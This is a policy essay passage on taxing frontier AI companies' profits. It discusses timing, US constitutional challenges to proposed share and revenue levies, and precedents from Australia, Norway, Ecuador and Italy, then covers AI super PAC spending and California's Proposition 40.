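One argument for acting early is that nobody yet knows which companies will win. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 trillion windfall, promising away 5% of it has an expected cost of $5 billion today. Once the company has won, the same promise costs $50 billion. The Windfall Clause makes this argument, which was more persuasive in 2020, when the field was open, than it is now for OpenAI or Anthropic. At last spring's valuation of $965 billion, 5% of Anthropic was worth $48 billion. At the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion it has since sought, 5% would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion.

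Another argument for acting early is that the owners will become harder to tax as they grow. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme version, an unlikely but very damaging outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Developers could also gain power in the way Mexico's carmakers did, just by becoming part of the local economy, as hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on them. Kobrin's findings on changing technology suggest that the government's bargaining position will get worse with time. If Vernon's account applied to AI, that position would improve and waiting would do the public little harm, but I find no equally good evidence that it applies to developers.

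Acting early also avoids some of the commitment problem. Investors can plan for a tax that exists before they sign their contracts, but a tax introduced after their projects are finished looks like a broken promise, even if the government never promised not to impose one.

Finally, governments need time to build the means of collecting the money. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a public transfer worth 11% of GDP, or $12,000 a year for each American adult. This depends on public capture, the fraction of AI income that the government collects through taxes, shareholdings or fees. At about 15%, roughly the effective federal corporate tax rate, AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are now. At 33%, the figure falls to 3.2 times.

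Raising capture further helps less. In the model, the required productivity is proportional to capture raised to the power −0.66, so even 100% capture would only lower it to about 1.6. Nayebi therefore recommends moderate capture and starting early on the administration it requires. Companies would report their domestic AI revenue, cloud payments, model royalties and income booked through affiliates before the profits become hard to find.

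The reporting proposal is sensible, but the model supports acting early less than it might seem to. It compares rates of capture, not the dates when governments reach them, so a government that reached 33% in 2035 would need the same AI productivity that year as one that had reached it in 2027. The model also counts all income from AI capital as "AI rents", including the normal return that investors require, and leaves out how investors would respond to a higher tax. Nayebi acknowledges that a levy that drives investment away may not raise more money.

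### The case for waiting

There are few frontier AI profits to tax yet. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models an economy where AI profits go to foreign owners, calls the rent "a bet on a future durable margin" and finds that competition could erode it. That uncertainty is a good reason not to plan spending around the money, but a weaker reason not to pass a rent tax, which would collect nothing if the rent never appeared.

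An early tax could also discourage investment. Faivre and Cen warn that developers might spend less on research and fall behind foreign rivals. A royalty does carry this risk, because it charges companies that are still losing money. But investors who expect a tax of unknown size will also hold back. A 50% chance that a later government takes half of the successful lab's surpluses costs its investors an expected $34 billion, while a 40% rent tax that is certain to apply costs them $14.8 billion. Passing the rent tax now would help only if investors believed that the next government would not add to it.

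The best argument for waiting is that lawmakers may choose the wrong design. Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure to avoid any limit based on a model's size or training, and such limits soon go out of date. It is also unclear whether a company that only adapts someone else's model counts as a developer. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing things that are easier to observe, such as profits or electricity use, or treating a company as an AI company if it advertises itself as one.

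An early deal based on a poor forecast can favour the companies as easily as hurt them. In Texas, the cost of a sales tax exemption for data centres has grown far beyond the original projections, according to *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks* (Williams, 2026).

The sensible compromise is to require reporting now and pass a rent tax with a generous uplift rate, so that it collects money only if large profits arrive. Lawmakers could then correct the definitions before much money depended on them. The political drawback is that few people will defend a tax that has not yet paid anyone.

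### States that live on AI income

A successful windfall scheme could create a different problem by ending the government's dependence on its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people partly because people make them money. Schools and roads, for example, help people work and pay taxes. If AI does the work, that reason to invest disappears, and citizens lose both wages and bargaining power.

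Irwin and colleagues compare states funded by AI to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that a state funded by AI profits would have less reason to develop its people's skills, and that democracy would lose one of its supports. Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. But a token tax is also income from AI, so it would not restore a government's financial interest in its workers.

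The record of oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

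Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to politics, arguing that rulers shared the money when they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. They put more faith in democracy, citing a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

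Some people expect human work to keep its value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the hope that people and AI will remain partners, and argues against it. Sam Altman expects people to keep an advantage because they care about other people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep their bargaining power, in politics as well as at work, as long as they remain indispensable to production. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but somebody needs a reason to fund the schools. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* raises a similar concern and proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, to keep the public involved in government.

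The federal government is far from depending on AI for its income. At its latest revenue, Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year under the 3% charge in H.R. 10044, roughly a tenth of one percent of what payroll taxes raise. The government would come to depend on AI mainly if wages, and the taxes on them, collapsed. Refusing a share of AI profits would not prevent that collapse, and would leave the government with less money to help people who had lost their jobs.

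## Whether the claim would hold up in court

American courts would probably uphold a tax on AI companies' profits or revenue. S. 4825, the Sanders bill that would take half of each large AI company's shares, would probably lose in its present form. It taxes what a company is worth and collects the tax in voting shares. Abroad, Australia's mining tax survived a constitutional challenge, while Ecuador had to pay two oil companies after a dispute that began with a levy of up to 99%.

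The Anti-Injunction Act, a federal law, stops courts from blocking the collection of a tax, so an American company would normally have to pay first and then sue for a refund. If the tax is in cash, the company loses little more than interest while it waits. But under S. 4825 the government would hold half the votes during the lawsuit, and a judge who ruled against it three years later could not easily undo what the government's directors had decided. The companies' lawyers would therefore argue from the first day that the levy is not a tax.

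### An excise, an income tax or a direct tax

The US Constitution attaches different conditions to different taxes. Congress can levy an excise, which is a tax on an activity or transaction, as long as it applies the same rule throughout the country. Congress must divide a direct tax, such as a tax on land, among the states in proportion to their population. The Sixteenth Amendment, adopted in 1913, freed income taxes from that requirement.

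Apportionment would make S. 4825 unworkable. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the US population, so its taxpayers would have to supply about $12 billion of the $7 trillion the sponsors expect, although the state has no frontier developer.

The sponsors call the levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", which has some precedent. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. From 1916 Congress charged companies an excise of 50 cents for every $1,000 of the fair value of their stock. But S. 4825 would take half of a company's shares, a rate a thousand times higher, and the amount has little to do with activity. A company with $201 million of AI receipts would give up the same fraction of its shares as one with $50 billion.

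In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the bill, say that courts could classify their tax as an excise, but concede that in economic effect it looks like a property tax. They expect opponents to argue that the tax must be apportioned, and reply that the scope of the apportionment rule is far from certain.

California's Proposition 40, a November 2026 ballot measure, used the excise label even more boldly. According to the Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, which opposes the measure, its text described a 5% charge on billionaires' net worth as an excise "on the activity of sustaining excessive accumulations of wealth". Federal apportionment does not bind states, but a court would worry about the same reasoning in a federal tax, because if keeping wealth counts as an activity, Congress could turn any property tax into an excise.

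The revenue charge in H.R. 10044, the Casar bill, is much more likely to hold up in court. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on the gross receipts of sugar refiners as an excise on the business of refining, and selling tokens is just as clearly a business.

Treating S. 4825 as an income tax would not help it in court, because a company would owe the shares even if it had never earned anything. Income tax law matters more for other ways of collecting a share of AI wealth, such as taxing investors each year on the rise in their shares' value. The main recent case is *Moore v. United States* (2024).

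Charles and Kathleen Moore owned part of an Indian company that made profits but paid them no dividends. A 2017 law imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for undistributed foreign profits, and the Moores had to pay $14,729. They argued that they had not "realized" any income, meaning that no gain had reached them through a dividend or a sale. The Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, on the narrow ground that the company itself had realized income and Congress could attribute that income to the shareholders and tax them on it.

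The Court therefore did not decide whether the Constitution requires realization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024), the majority also said it was not ruling on taxes on wealth, net worth or appreciation. Four justices (Barrett, Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch) took the view that income must be realized, so opponents of a tax on paper gains would need one more vote. Justice Jackson suggested that the 2017 tax might be valid anyway, as an excise on the privilege of doing business through a controlled foreign corporation. That suggestion, which no other justice joined, is the closest *Moore* comes to supporting S. 4825.

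Lawyers disagree about what the case implies for Congress's taxing power. Batchelder, Glogower and colleagues (2024) argue that its logic weakens attempts to sharply limit that power. The Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* cites language in the majority opinion that would undermine a wealth tax, including a remark that a tax on net worth might be a tax on property. Both readings are plausible because the majority tried not to settle the matter.

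*Moore* helps the case for a rent tax. A developer that moves profit to a foreign affiliate can expect Congress to tax its American owners on that profit, and the Court has confirmed that Congress may do so.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Ordinary taxes are not takings, as the Supreme Court repeated in 2013. The dispute over S. 4825 is about whether Congress can demand half of a company's shares as a tax.

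Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling the plan a tax would not make it constitutional. If it did, the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. Taking only half makes no difference, he argues, because the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. His main objection is that the government would gain control, which is a central part of ownership and which Sen. Bernie Sanders openly wants. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, supports this point by promising that the fund will use its votes to block company decisions.

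Supporters rely on *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), a U.S. Supreme Court case about oyster shells. Maryland required oyster packers to hand over 10% of their empty shells, which the state put back in the water to maintain the oyster beds. The Court upheld this as a tax and not a taking, because shells were "ordinary articles of commerce". Bearer-Friend and Polcz say in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that company shares readily fit the same description.

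The main counterargument to the oyster case comes from a later case about raisins. To keep prices up, a federal programme made growers surrender part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, and that the government could not demand the raisins as a condition of letting growers sell the rest, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Chief Justice Roberts dismissed the Maryland precedent, writing that "Raisins are not like oysters", as quoted in The New York Times. Wild oysters had belonged to the state before anyone caught them, while the raisins were the growers' own.

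This may explain why S. 4825 opens by declaring AI a public resource. If a court accepted that, AI shares would look more like Maryland's oysters than the raisins in *Horne*. I doubt that a court would, because Maryland already owned its oysters under state law, and a declaration by Congress does not give the public title to a company's models. The better reply to *Horne* is that the raisin programme regulated a market, and nobody had presented it as a tax.

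Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider fungibility the biggest hurdle. An asset is fungible if any other of its kind can replace it, as one dollar replaces another. On one reading of the case law, a demand for money is a tax, but a demand for a specific, irreplaceable thing is a taking. They point out that many financial transactions treat publicly traded shares as equivalent to cash, though no court has ruled on the point for tax purposes. Their argument is harder to make for S. 4825, which requires new shares in the particular company and does not let it substitute cash or repurchased shares. Maryland, by contrast, could ask for the market value of the shells in money.

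Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose whether to pay in shares. A dollar amount would also make it clear when the government had taken more than it was owed. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that a county could seize a home to recover unpaid tax but could not keep more than the debt.

At 50%, though, the choice would mean little. At last spring's valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would owe about $482 billion, far more than the $131 billion it held by October. At 5% it would owe about $48 billion and would have a real choice. It might then pay cash, which would leave the public with no votes.

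Supporters also argue that existing shareholders would keep all their shares. The company would issue new ones, which would make the existing shares worth less, and a fall in value is usually harder to challenge than a seizure. This argument is reasonable when applied to money but weaker when applied to control, because a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

The U.S. Senate bill also goes further than the article behind it, which did not envisage a controlling stake. Under the bill, nobody could sue the government's directors for putting public goals ahead of profit, and investors' lawyers would cite that clause prominently in a court challenge.

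#### What a defeat would cost

If a court found a taking, the government might keep the shares but have to pay their fair market value, the usual remedy. By the sponsors' estimate, that would be about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

The courts could also uphold the share tax but strike down the protection for the fund's independence. Under S. 4825, the president could dismiss the seven commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since 2020, however, the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Without that protection, the White House could control half the votes in every large AI company.

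### Payments agreed without a new law

The Trump administration has claimed a share of technology revenue without asking Congress. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China in return for export licences. No statute set the rate. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

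The Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the harbour services the ship used. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect. The law on export controls also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

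In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China if the government received 25%. This time the administration sought a legal basis for its share, and in January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China enter the United States for testing, so the government could tax them as imports. Chips for American data centres were exempt.

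The tariff is much easier to defend than the 15% payment. Congress has authorised tariffs under Section 232, and the Supreme Court's February decision against emergency tariffs concerned a different law. A challenger could still argue that a duty on chips passing through on their way to China is really an export tax. Nvidia has had little reason to make that argument, because it wanted the licences more than the money, and outsiders generally cannot sue over a tax that someone else pays.

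Negotiated shareholdings raise similar legal questions. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, write that the administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority from Congress. They doubt that a deal is voluntary when the government controls a company's contracts, antitrust cases and permits. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argues that such pressure makes the deals takings too. Somin thinks the deals raise legal objections but are less obviously unconstitutional than S. 4825.

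OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would probably be safe from lawsuits because, as with the Nvidia payments, the company giving it up wants the deal. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could unwind a stake that exists only by contract. Few people could sue to stop that either.

The ban on export taxes could also affect a token tax, because a sale by an American developer to a customer in London might count as an export. The ban covers "articles", and it is unsettled whether access to a model is one. A tax on profit avoids the question, because the Supreme Court decided in 1918 that Congress may tax exporters' net income.

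### Fortescue's challenge to Australia's mining tax

Australia introduced its Minerals Resource Rent Tax on iron ore and coal in July 2012. The iron ore company Fortescue Metals Group challenged it in the High Court, the country's highest court, with support from the state governments of Western Australia and Queensland.

The central issue in the case was that mining companies could subtract the royalties they paid to the states from their federal rent tax. A company that owed $300 million in rent tax before subtracting royalties, and had paid its state $100 million, would pay the federal government $200 million. If the state cut its royalty to $60 million to attract mines, the federal bill would rise to $240 million, and the company would still pay $300 million in total.

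Fortescue argued that the federal tax discriminated between states, because companies in low-royalty states paid more of it, and that it interfered with the states' power to encourage mining. In August 2013 the judges unanimously rejected the challenge. They found that the federal rule was the same everywhere, that the differences came from the states' own choices, and that each state could still set its own royalty.

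The US Supreme Court was similarly tolerant in 1983, when it unanimously upheld a windfall tax on oil that exempted some Alaskan production. Congress had good reasons for the exemption, including the cost of drilling in the Arctic. An AI tax could probably treat some regions differently if Congress had similarly good reasons.

Winning in court did not make Australia's tax last. Parliament repealed it in 2014, after a change of government.

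### Ecuador's 99% levy

In 2006 Ecuador began taking 50% of oil companies' revenue above the oil price at the time they signed their contracts. In October 2007 it raised the rate to 99%. If oil was $25 a barrel at signing and later sold for $65, the government's share of the extra $40 rose from $20 to $39.60, leaving the company 40 cents.

Burlington Resources, an American company owned by ConocoPhillips, and Perenco, which a French family controlled, were partners in oil fields in Ecuador. In 2008 each company brought a case against the levy under its own country's investment treaty with Ecuador. In 2009 Ecuador seized oil to collect the levy, the companies stopped work, and the state took over the fields.

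Burlington's arbitrators decided in 2012 that even the 99% levy was not an expropriation, because the company had not shown that its investment could no longer earn a return. They decided that the takeover of the fields was an expropriation, and in 2017 they awarded Burlington about $380 million. Perenco's arbitrators decided in 2014 that the 50% rate was acceptable but that the 99% rate broke Ecuador's promise of fair and equitable treatment. In 2019 they awarded Perenco about $449 million, mainly for losses that included those from the later termination of its contracts. Both tribunals also ordered the companies to pay for environmental damage.

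The treaties explain much of the difference. The American treaty allowed investors to challenge taxes on only a few grounds, chiefly expropriation, so Burlington could not use the fairness argument that succeeded for Perenco.

A foreign investor in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a harder time. SoftBank, a large Japanese shareholder in OpenAI, has no treaty that would let it bring such a case against the United States. GIC, which invests for Singapore's government and owns shares in Anthropic, could use the trade agreement between the two countries. But the two governments' tax authorities would first review any claim that a tax is an expropriation, and they could end the claim by agreeing within six months that it is not. If the claim survived, GIC would have to explain why losing half its stake was worse than Burlington's loss of 99% of its extra revenue.

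The Fifth Amendment gives foreign investors more protection. It covers their property in the United States, and if a court decides that the government has appropriated their shares, they do not have to prove that the rest of their investment has become worthless.

Treaties matter more to a small country that taxes an American developer. A developer that only sells over the internet may have no investment there for a treaty to protect, but one that has built a data centre probably does. A 3% levy on sales would be far from Ecuador's 99% levy, but a law that seized the data centre when the developer refused to pay would be much closer to it.

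### The safest instruments and their price

Under US law, the instruments rank roughly as follows, from safest to riskiest.

| Instrument | Main legal risk | What the public gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher corporate income tax | Almost none | Any claim on AI companies in particular |
| Rent tax on realized profits | Low, if Congress defines the taxpayers reasonably | Early revenue |
| Shares bought at market price | Low, if Congress approves the purchase | Most of the windfall, because the price already includes expected profits |
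| Token or revenue tax | Low at home, unsettled on foreign sales | The link to profit |
| Negotiated shares or payments | Unclear authority, but few people able to sue | Protection from the next administration |
| Tax set in dollars, payable in shares | Substantial, because it may be a direct tax | Votes, if companies pay cash |
| S. 4825 | High, as a direct tax and as a taking | Nothing on paper |

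A government that mainly wants control could take a golden share, which carries special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, but little or no claim on profit. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) prefers a golden share for AI. Avi-Yonah supports the aims of the Bearer-Friend and Polcz plan but doubts that it would raise much money, because AI companies rarely pay dividends. If Congress imposed a golden share without payment, it could still face a takings claim, since a veto is also a form of control. Rules that apply to every developer, like those for public utilities, would be legally safer.

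Congress could also find out early whether a contested tax was legal. Proposition 40 provides for a lawsuit intended to get a ruling from California's Supreme Court by November 2027. A federal share tax could also set a deadline for the courts and bar the government from voting its shares until they had ruled. Companies would then have less reason to call the tax a seizure, and Congress would know whether it owed them trillions of dollars before promising the money to anyone.

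## Surviving the industry's campaign against it

A tax that would hold up in court can still fail if the industry that would pay it campaigns against it. In 2010, Australian mining companies took two months to get a proposed 40% tax on their profits replaced with a much weaker one, and the prime minister who had proposed the original tax lost his job. Norway's salmon farmers fought a similar tax in 2022 and 2023, but only got the rate reduced. AI companies have started spending heavily on elections, and in November 2026 California's technology billionaires helped defeat a tax on their wealth.

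### Australia's mining tax, May to July 2010

On 2 May 2010, Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax. From July 2012, it would take 40% of a mine's profit above a return equal to the interest rate on government bonds, then about 6%. The government would refund the royalties that companies paid to the states and bear 40% of the losses on failed projects. This made the tax similar to the cash-flow tax described earlier.

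The idea came from a review of the whole tax system led by Ken Henry, the head of the Treasury. The mining industry had told the review that it would prefer a profit-based charge to royalties. But the government had kept the finished review private since December, and it set the rate and the threshold without consulting the companies. It also applied the tax to existing mines. The budget nine days later included A$12 billion from the tax in its first two years. The government had already promised that money for a lower company tax rate, retirement savings and infrastructure, so any concession to the miners would leave those plans short of money.

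The industry's advertisements began within days. Mandatory disclosures later showed that companies had spent about A$22 million on political activity in roughly six weeks. The Minerals Council of Australia, the main lobby group, spent A$17.2 million, BHP Billiton A$4.2 million and Rio Tinto about A$0.5 million. The government also planned a A$38.5 million campaign with public money. To start it quickly, ministers exempted it from their own rules on government advertising. Rudd had called such advertising a cancer on democracy before he took office.

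The miners' most quoted figure was a tax rate of 57%. On each A$100 of profit above the threshold, the new tax would take A$40, and the company tax, at its planned rate of 28%, would take A$16.80 of the remaining A$60. That makes A$56.80, so the figure was correct for profit above the threshold but too high for a mine's total profit. A mine with A$1 billion invested and a profit of A$160 million would pay A$40 million of the new tax and A$33.6 million of company tax, or 46% of its profit.

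The advertisements also warned about jobs and retirement savings, which most Australian workers hold partly in mining shares. Companies complained that the government was changing the rules for mines they had already paid for. Fortescue put projects worth more than A$15 billion on hold, and Xstrata suspended A$586 million of spending in Queensland. In June, Gina Rinehart and Andrew Forrest, two of the country's richest people, addressed a protest in Perth.

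Rudd's popularity had begun to fall before the tax announcement. He had shelved a plan for emissions trading in late April, and his approval rating dropped 11 points, to 39%, in a Newspoll survey mostly completed before the announcement. Nielsen's polls on the tax itself found a little under half of voters against it and a little over 40% in favour, and the gap widened slightly between May and June.

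On 24 June, Labor's members of parliament replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard. She cancelled the government's advertisements and asked the miners to stop theirs, which they did. On 2 July she announced a deal with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The new tax would cover only iron ore and coal, at an effective rate of 22.5% on profit above the bond rate plus seven percentage points. At a 6% bond rate, the mine in the example would pay about A$7 million instead of A$40 million, though the government would no longer share the mine's losses.

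Treasury figures released the next year showed that the first tax would have raised A$99 billion over ten years and its replacement A$38.5 billion, so the deal cost about A$60 billion in revenue. On that forecast, the industry saved more than A$2,700 for every dollar it spent on the campaign. The replacement tax started in 2012 and lasted two years.

### Why the Australian government gave way

The polls don't fit very well with the most popular explanation for Rudd's removal, which is advertising. His largest fall in the polls came before the advertisements started. In the last Newspoll before his removal, Labor led the opposition by 52% to 48% after voters' second preferences were counted. Opinion on the tax moved only a few points in six weeks of heavy advertising. The campaign probably had more effect on Labor politicians than on voters, because the politicians expected an election within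 months and held vulnerable seats in the mining states of Queensland and Western Australia. They also had other reasons to want Rudd gone, including his habit of making decisions with a few close colleagues.

The second explanation is fear of lost investment. The political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor studied the case as an example of structural power, the influence companies have because a government needs them to invest. They argue that this power depends on ideas, because a threat to stop investing works only if ministers or voters believe it. Companies therefore have to persuade the public that the threat is real. In 2010 there were good reasons to doubt the miners' threat. The ore could not be moved, China was buying all it could, and the tax was designed to leave good projects profitable. Mining investment more than doubled over the next two years, but this was under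 the weaker tax and with high ore prices, so it doesn't prove that the 40% tax would have been harmless.

The government's mistakes explain why the threat was easy to believe. It called any return above 6% a "super profit", which sounded absurd to anyone who knew that miners need a much higher return to take risks. The low threshold had an economic justification, because the government's guarantee to refund 40% of losses would remove much of the risk on its share. But the companies did not trust a future government to pay, and said that their banks would not lend against the promise. Few voters heard about the refund. The government then had to defend an unfamiliar tax, whose revenue it had already allocated, against companies that had learned the details from the news.

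The government's mistakes seem to have mattered most, since they gave the miners so much to criticize with only a small amount of advertising. Consultation would not have stopped the miners from campaigning, but it could have removed the complaint about the 6% threshold, which the government gave up anyway.

### Norway's salmon tax

Norway is a good comparison because its government proposed the same rate and faced a similar campaign. Salmon farmers need licences to use sheltered coastal water, and because licences are limited, the farmers earn more than a normal return. In 2019, an official committee recommended a 40% resource rent tax on fish farming. The industry objected, and the government at the time introduced a small charge per kilogram instead.

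A Labour-led government proposed the 40% tax again in September 2022, to start on 1 January 2023. Shares in SalMar, one of the largest producers, fell about 30% in a day. Companies froze investments and announced layoffs. Some of the trouble came from the tax's design, which valued fish at the current market price even when a farmer had already sold them under a fixed-price contract. Farmers could owe tax on income they never received, so trading in these contracts largely stopped. The government soon agreed to use the contract price.

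A public consultation ran until January, and in March the government lowered its proposal to 35%. The government had no majority in parliament, so it made a deal with the Liberal Party and a single-issue party with one seat. In May 2023 parliament approved an effective rate of 25%, backdated to January. Each company could deduct NOK 70 million before any tax was due, which spared most small farms. Together with the ordinary 22% company tax, the marginal rate was 47%.

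The industry's campaign therefore cut the tax rate by more than a third, but the tax became law. One reason is that Norway's government had more time than Australia's, which faced an election within months. Norway's parliament sits for a fixed four years, and the next election was not until 2025. The tax did not make Labour popular, and in the local elections of September 2023 the party lost its place as the largest for the first time since 1924. But nobody could force an early national election, and Labour won the one in 2025.

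The tax also had defenders, because coastal municipalities were to receive around half of the combined revenue. The places where the industry threatened jobs therefore stood to gain from it. The government could also bargain down from its opening rate of 40% to 25% and still have a useful tax, because it had not committed all the expected revenue in advance.

### Falling share prices

A fall in share prices puts pressure on a government faster than advertising does, and nobody has to organise it. Investors sell because they expect the tax to lower profits, and the fall then becomes an argument against it.

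Italy backed down on its bank tax in about a day. On the evening of 7 August 2023, the government announced a 40% tax on the extra profit that banks were making from higher interest rates. The next day, shares in Intesa Sanpaolo, the largest bank, fell almost 9%, and Italian banks together lost around €9 billion of market value. That evening, the finance ministry capped the tax at 0.1% of each bank's assets, and bank shares recovered some of their losses. The European Central Bank criticised the tax in September. The final law let a bank avoid paying if it instead put two and a half times the amount of the tax into its reserves. All the big banks did this, and the state collected almost nothing.

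The government had hoped to raise less than €3 billion from the levy, so the fall in market value was more than three times the expected revenue. Investors were probably pricing in the chance that a government that had announced one tax overnight would announce another. This is the commitment problem from the previous sections, and it makes a surprise tax more expensive than the same tax announced slowly.

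South Korea's experience in May 2026 is harder to interpret. After an official raised the idea of a "national dividend", the Kospi, the main share index, fell as much as 5.1% during the day and closed about 2.3% lower. The idea was not in a bill and had no rate or start date. It probably did not cause the whole fall, since the index regained more than half of the loss within hours and share prices fall for many reasons at once. In Italy, bank shares fell much further than those of other companies and recovered when the ministry announced the cap, which is strong evidence that the tax caused the fall. A one-day drop in a whole index is much weaker evidence. Mining shares also fell in May 2010, but so did shares around the world, because investors were worried about Greek debt.

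Politicians may not wait for this analysis, because opponents can blame a tax for a 5% fall whatever caused it. The Korean index contains two of the largest beneficiaries of AI, Samsung and SK Hynix. An AI tax in the United States would be open to the same attack. Under S. 4825, the Sanders bill, the government would take half of each large AI company, so a rational investor would pay roughly half as much for a share as soon as the bill looked certain to pass. Pension funds hold many of those shares. Sponsors could limit the shock by publishing the rate, the cap and the treatment of existing investments together on the first day, unlike Italy, which published its cap a day late.

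### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, an industry can spend on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

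The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

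Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

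AI super PACs were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. In Leading the Future's largest bet on a close race, two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who was running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

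White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at twelve competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency committees had spent money. The committees' side lost nine. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. The Anthropic-backed side won a House seat in Colorado, where Public First had spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent.

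These results are weak evidence that political money has stopped working. Democrats won almost everywhere, and both networks had backed Republicans who lost. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes. In a year that favoured Republicans, the same spending might have looked shrewd. The elections did, however, weaken politicians' fear of being the next target, which is how a super PAC influences those it never spends money on.

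The campaign was also about regulation rather than tax. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the committees backed by OpenAI's circle aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Under the Casar bill's 3% charge, Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year, so the $79 million that the two networks spent equals about two weeks of its tax. Australian miners and California billionaires had much more money at stake for each dollar they spent on advertising, and AI companies could afford to fight a tax the same way.

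The companies might not fight together. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from models, while Leading the Future's donors have shown no sign of wanting one. A government could use this split, as Gillard did when she negotiated with three large miners and left out the smaller ones. Her deal also shows the danger, because the large miners got terms that suited them, and Fortescue, which had no part in the talks, challenged the tax in court. S. 4825 would probably unite the industry, since it would apply to every large company regardless of which network it funds.

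### California's Proposition 40

The closest American test of a tax on technology wealth was California's vote on Proposition 40 on 3 November 2026. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of roughly 200 billionaires. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored it to replace federal health funding that the state was losing. Supporters expected it to raise about $100 billion over five years.

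California voters rejected Proposition 40, the proposed billionaire tax, with 52% against, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They also approved Proposition 42, a rival measure that bans new state taxes on financial assets. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reported that it led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted. Proposition 40 would have set in motion a lawsuit to get an early ruling on whether such a tax is legal, and that lawsuit will not happen now.

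#### The money against it

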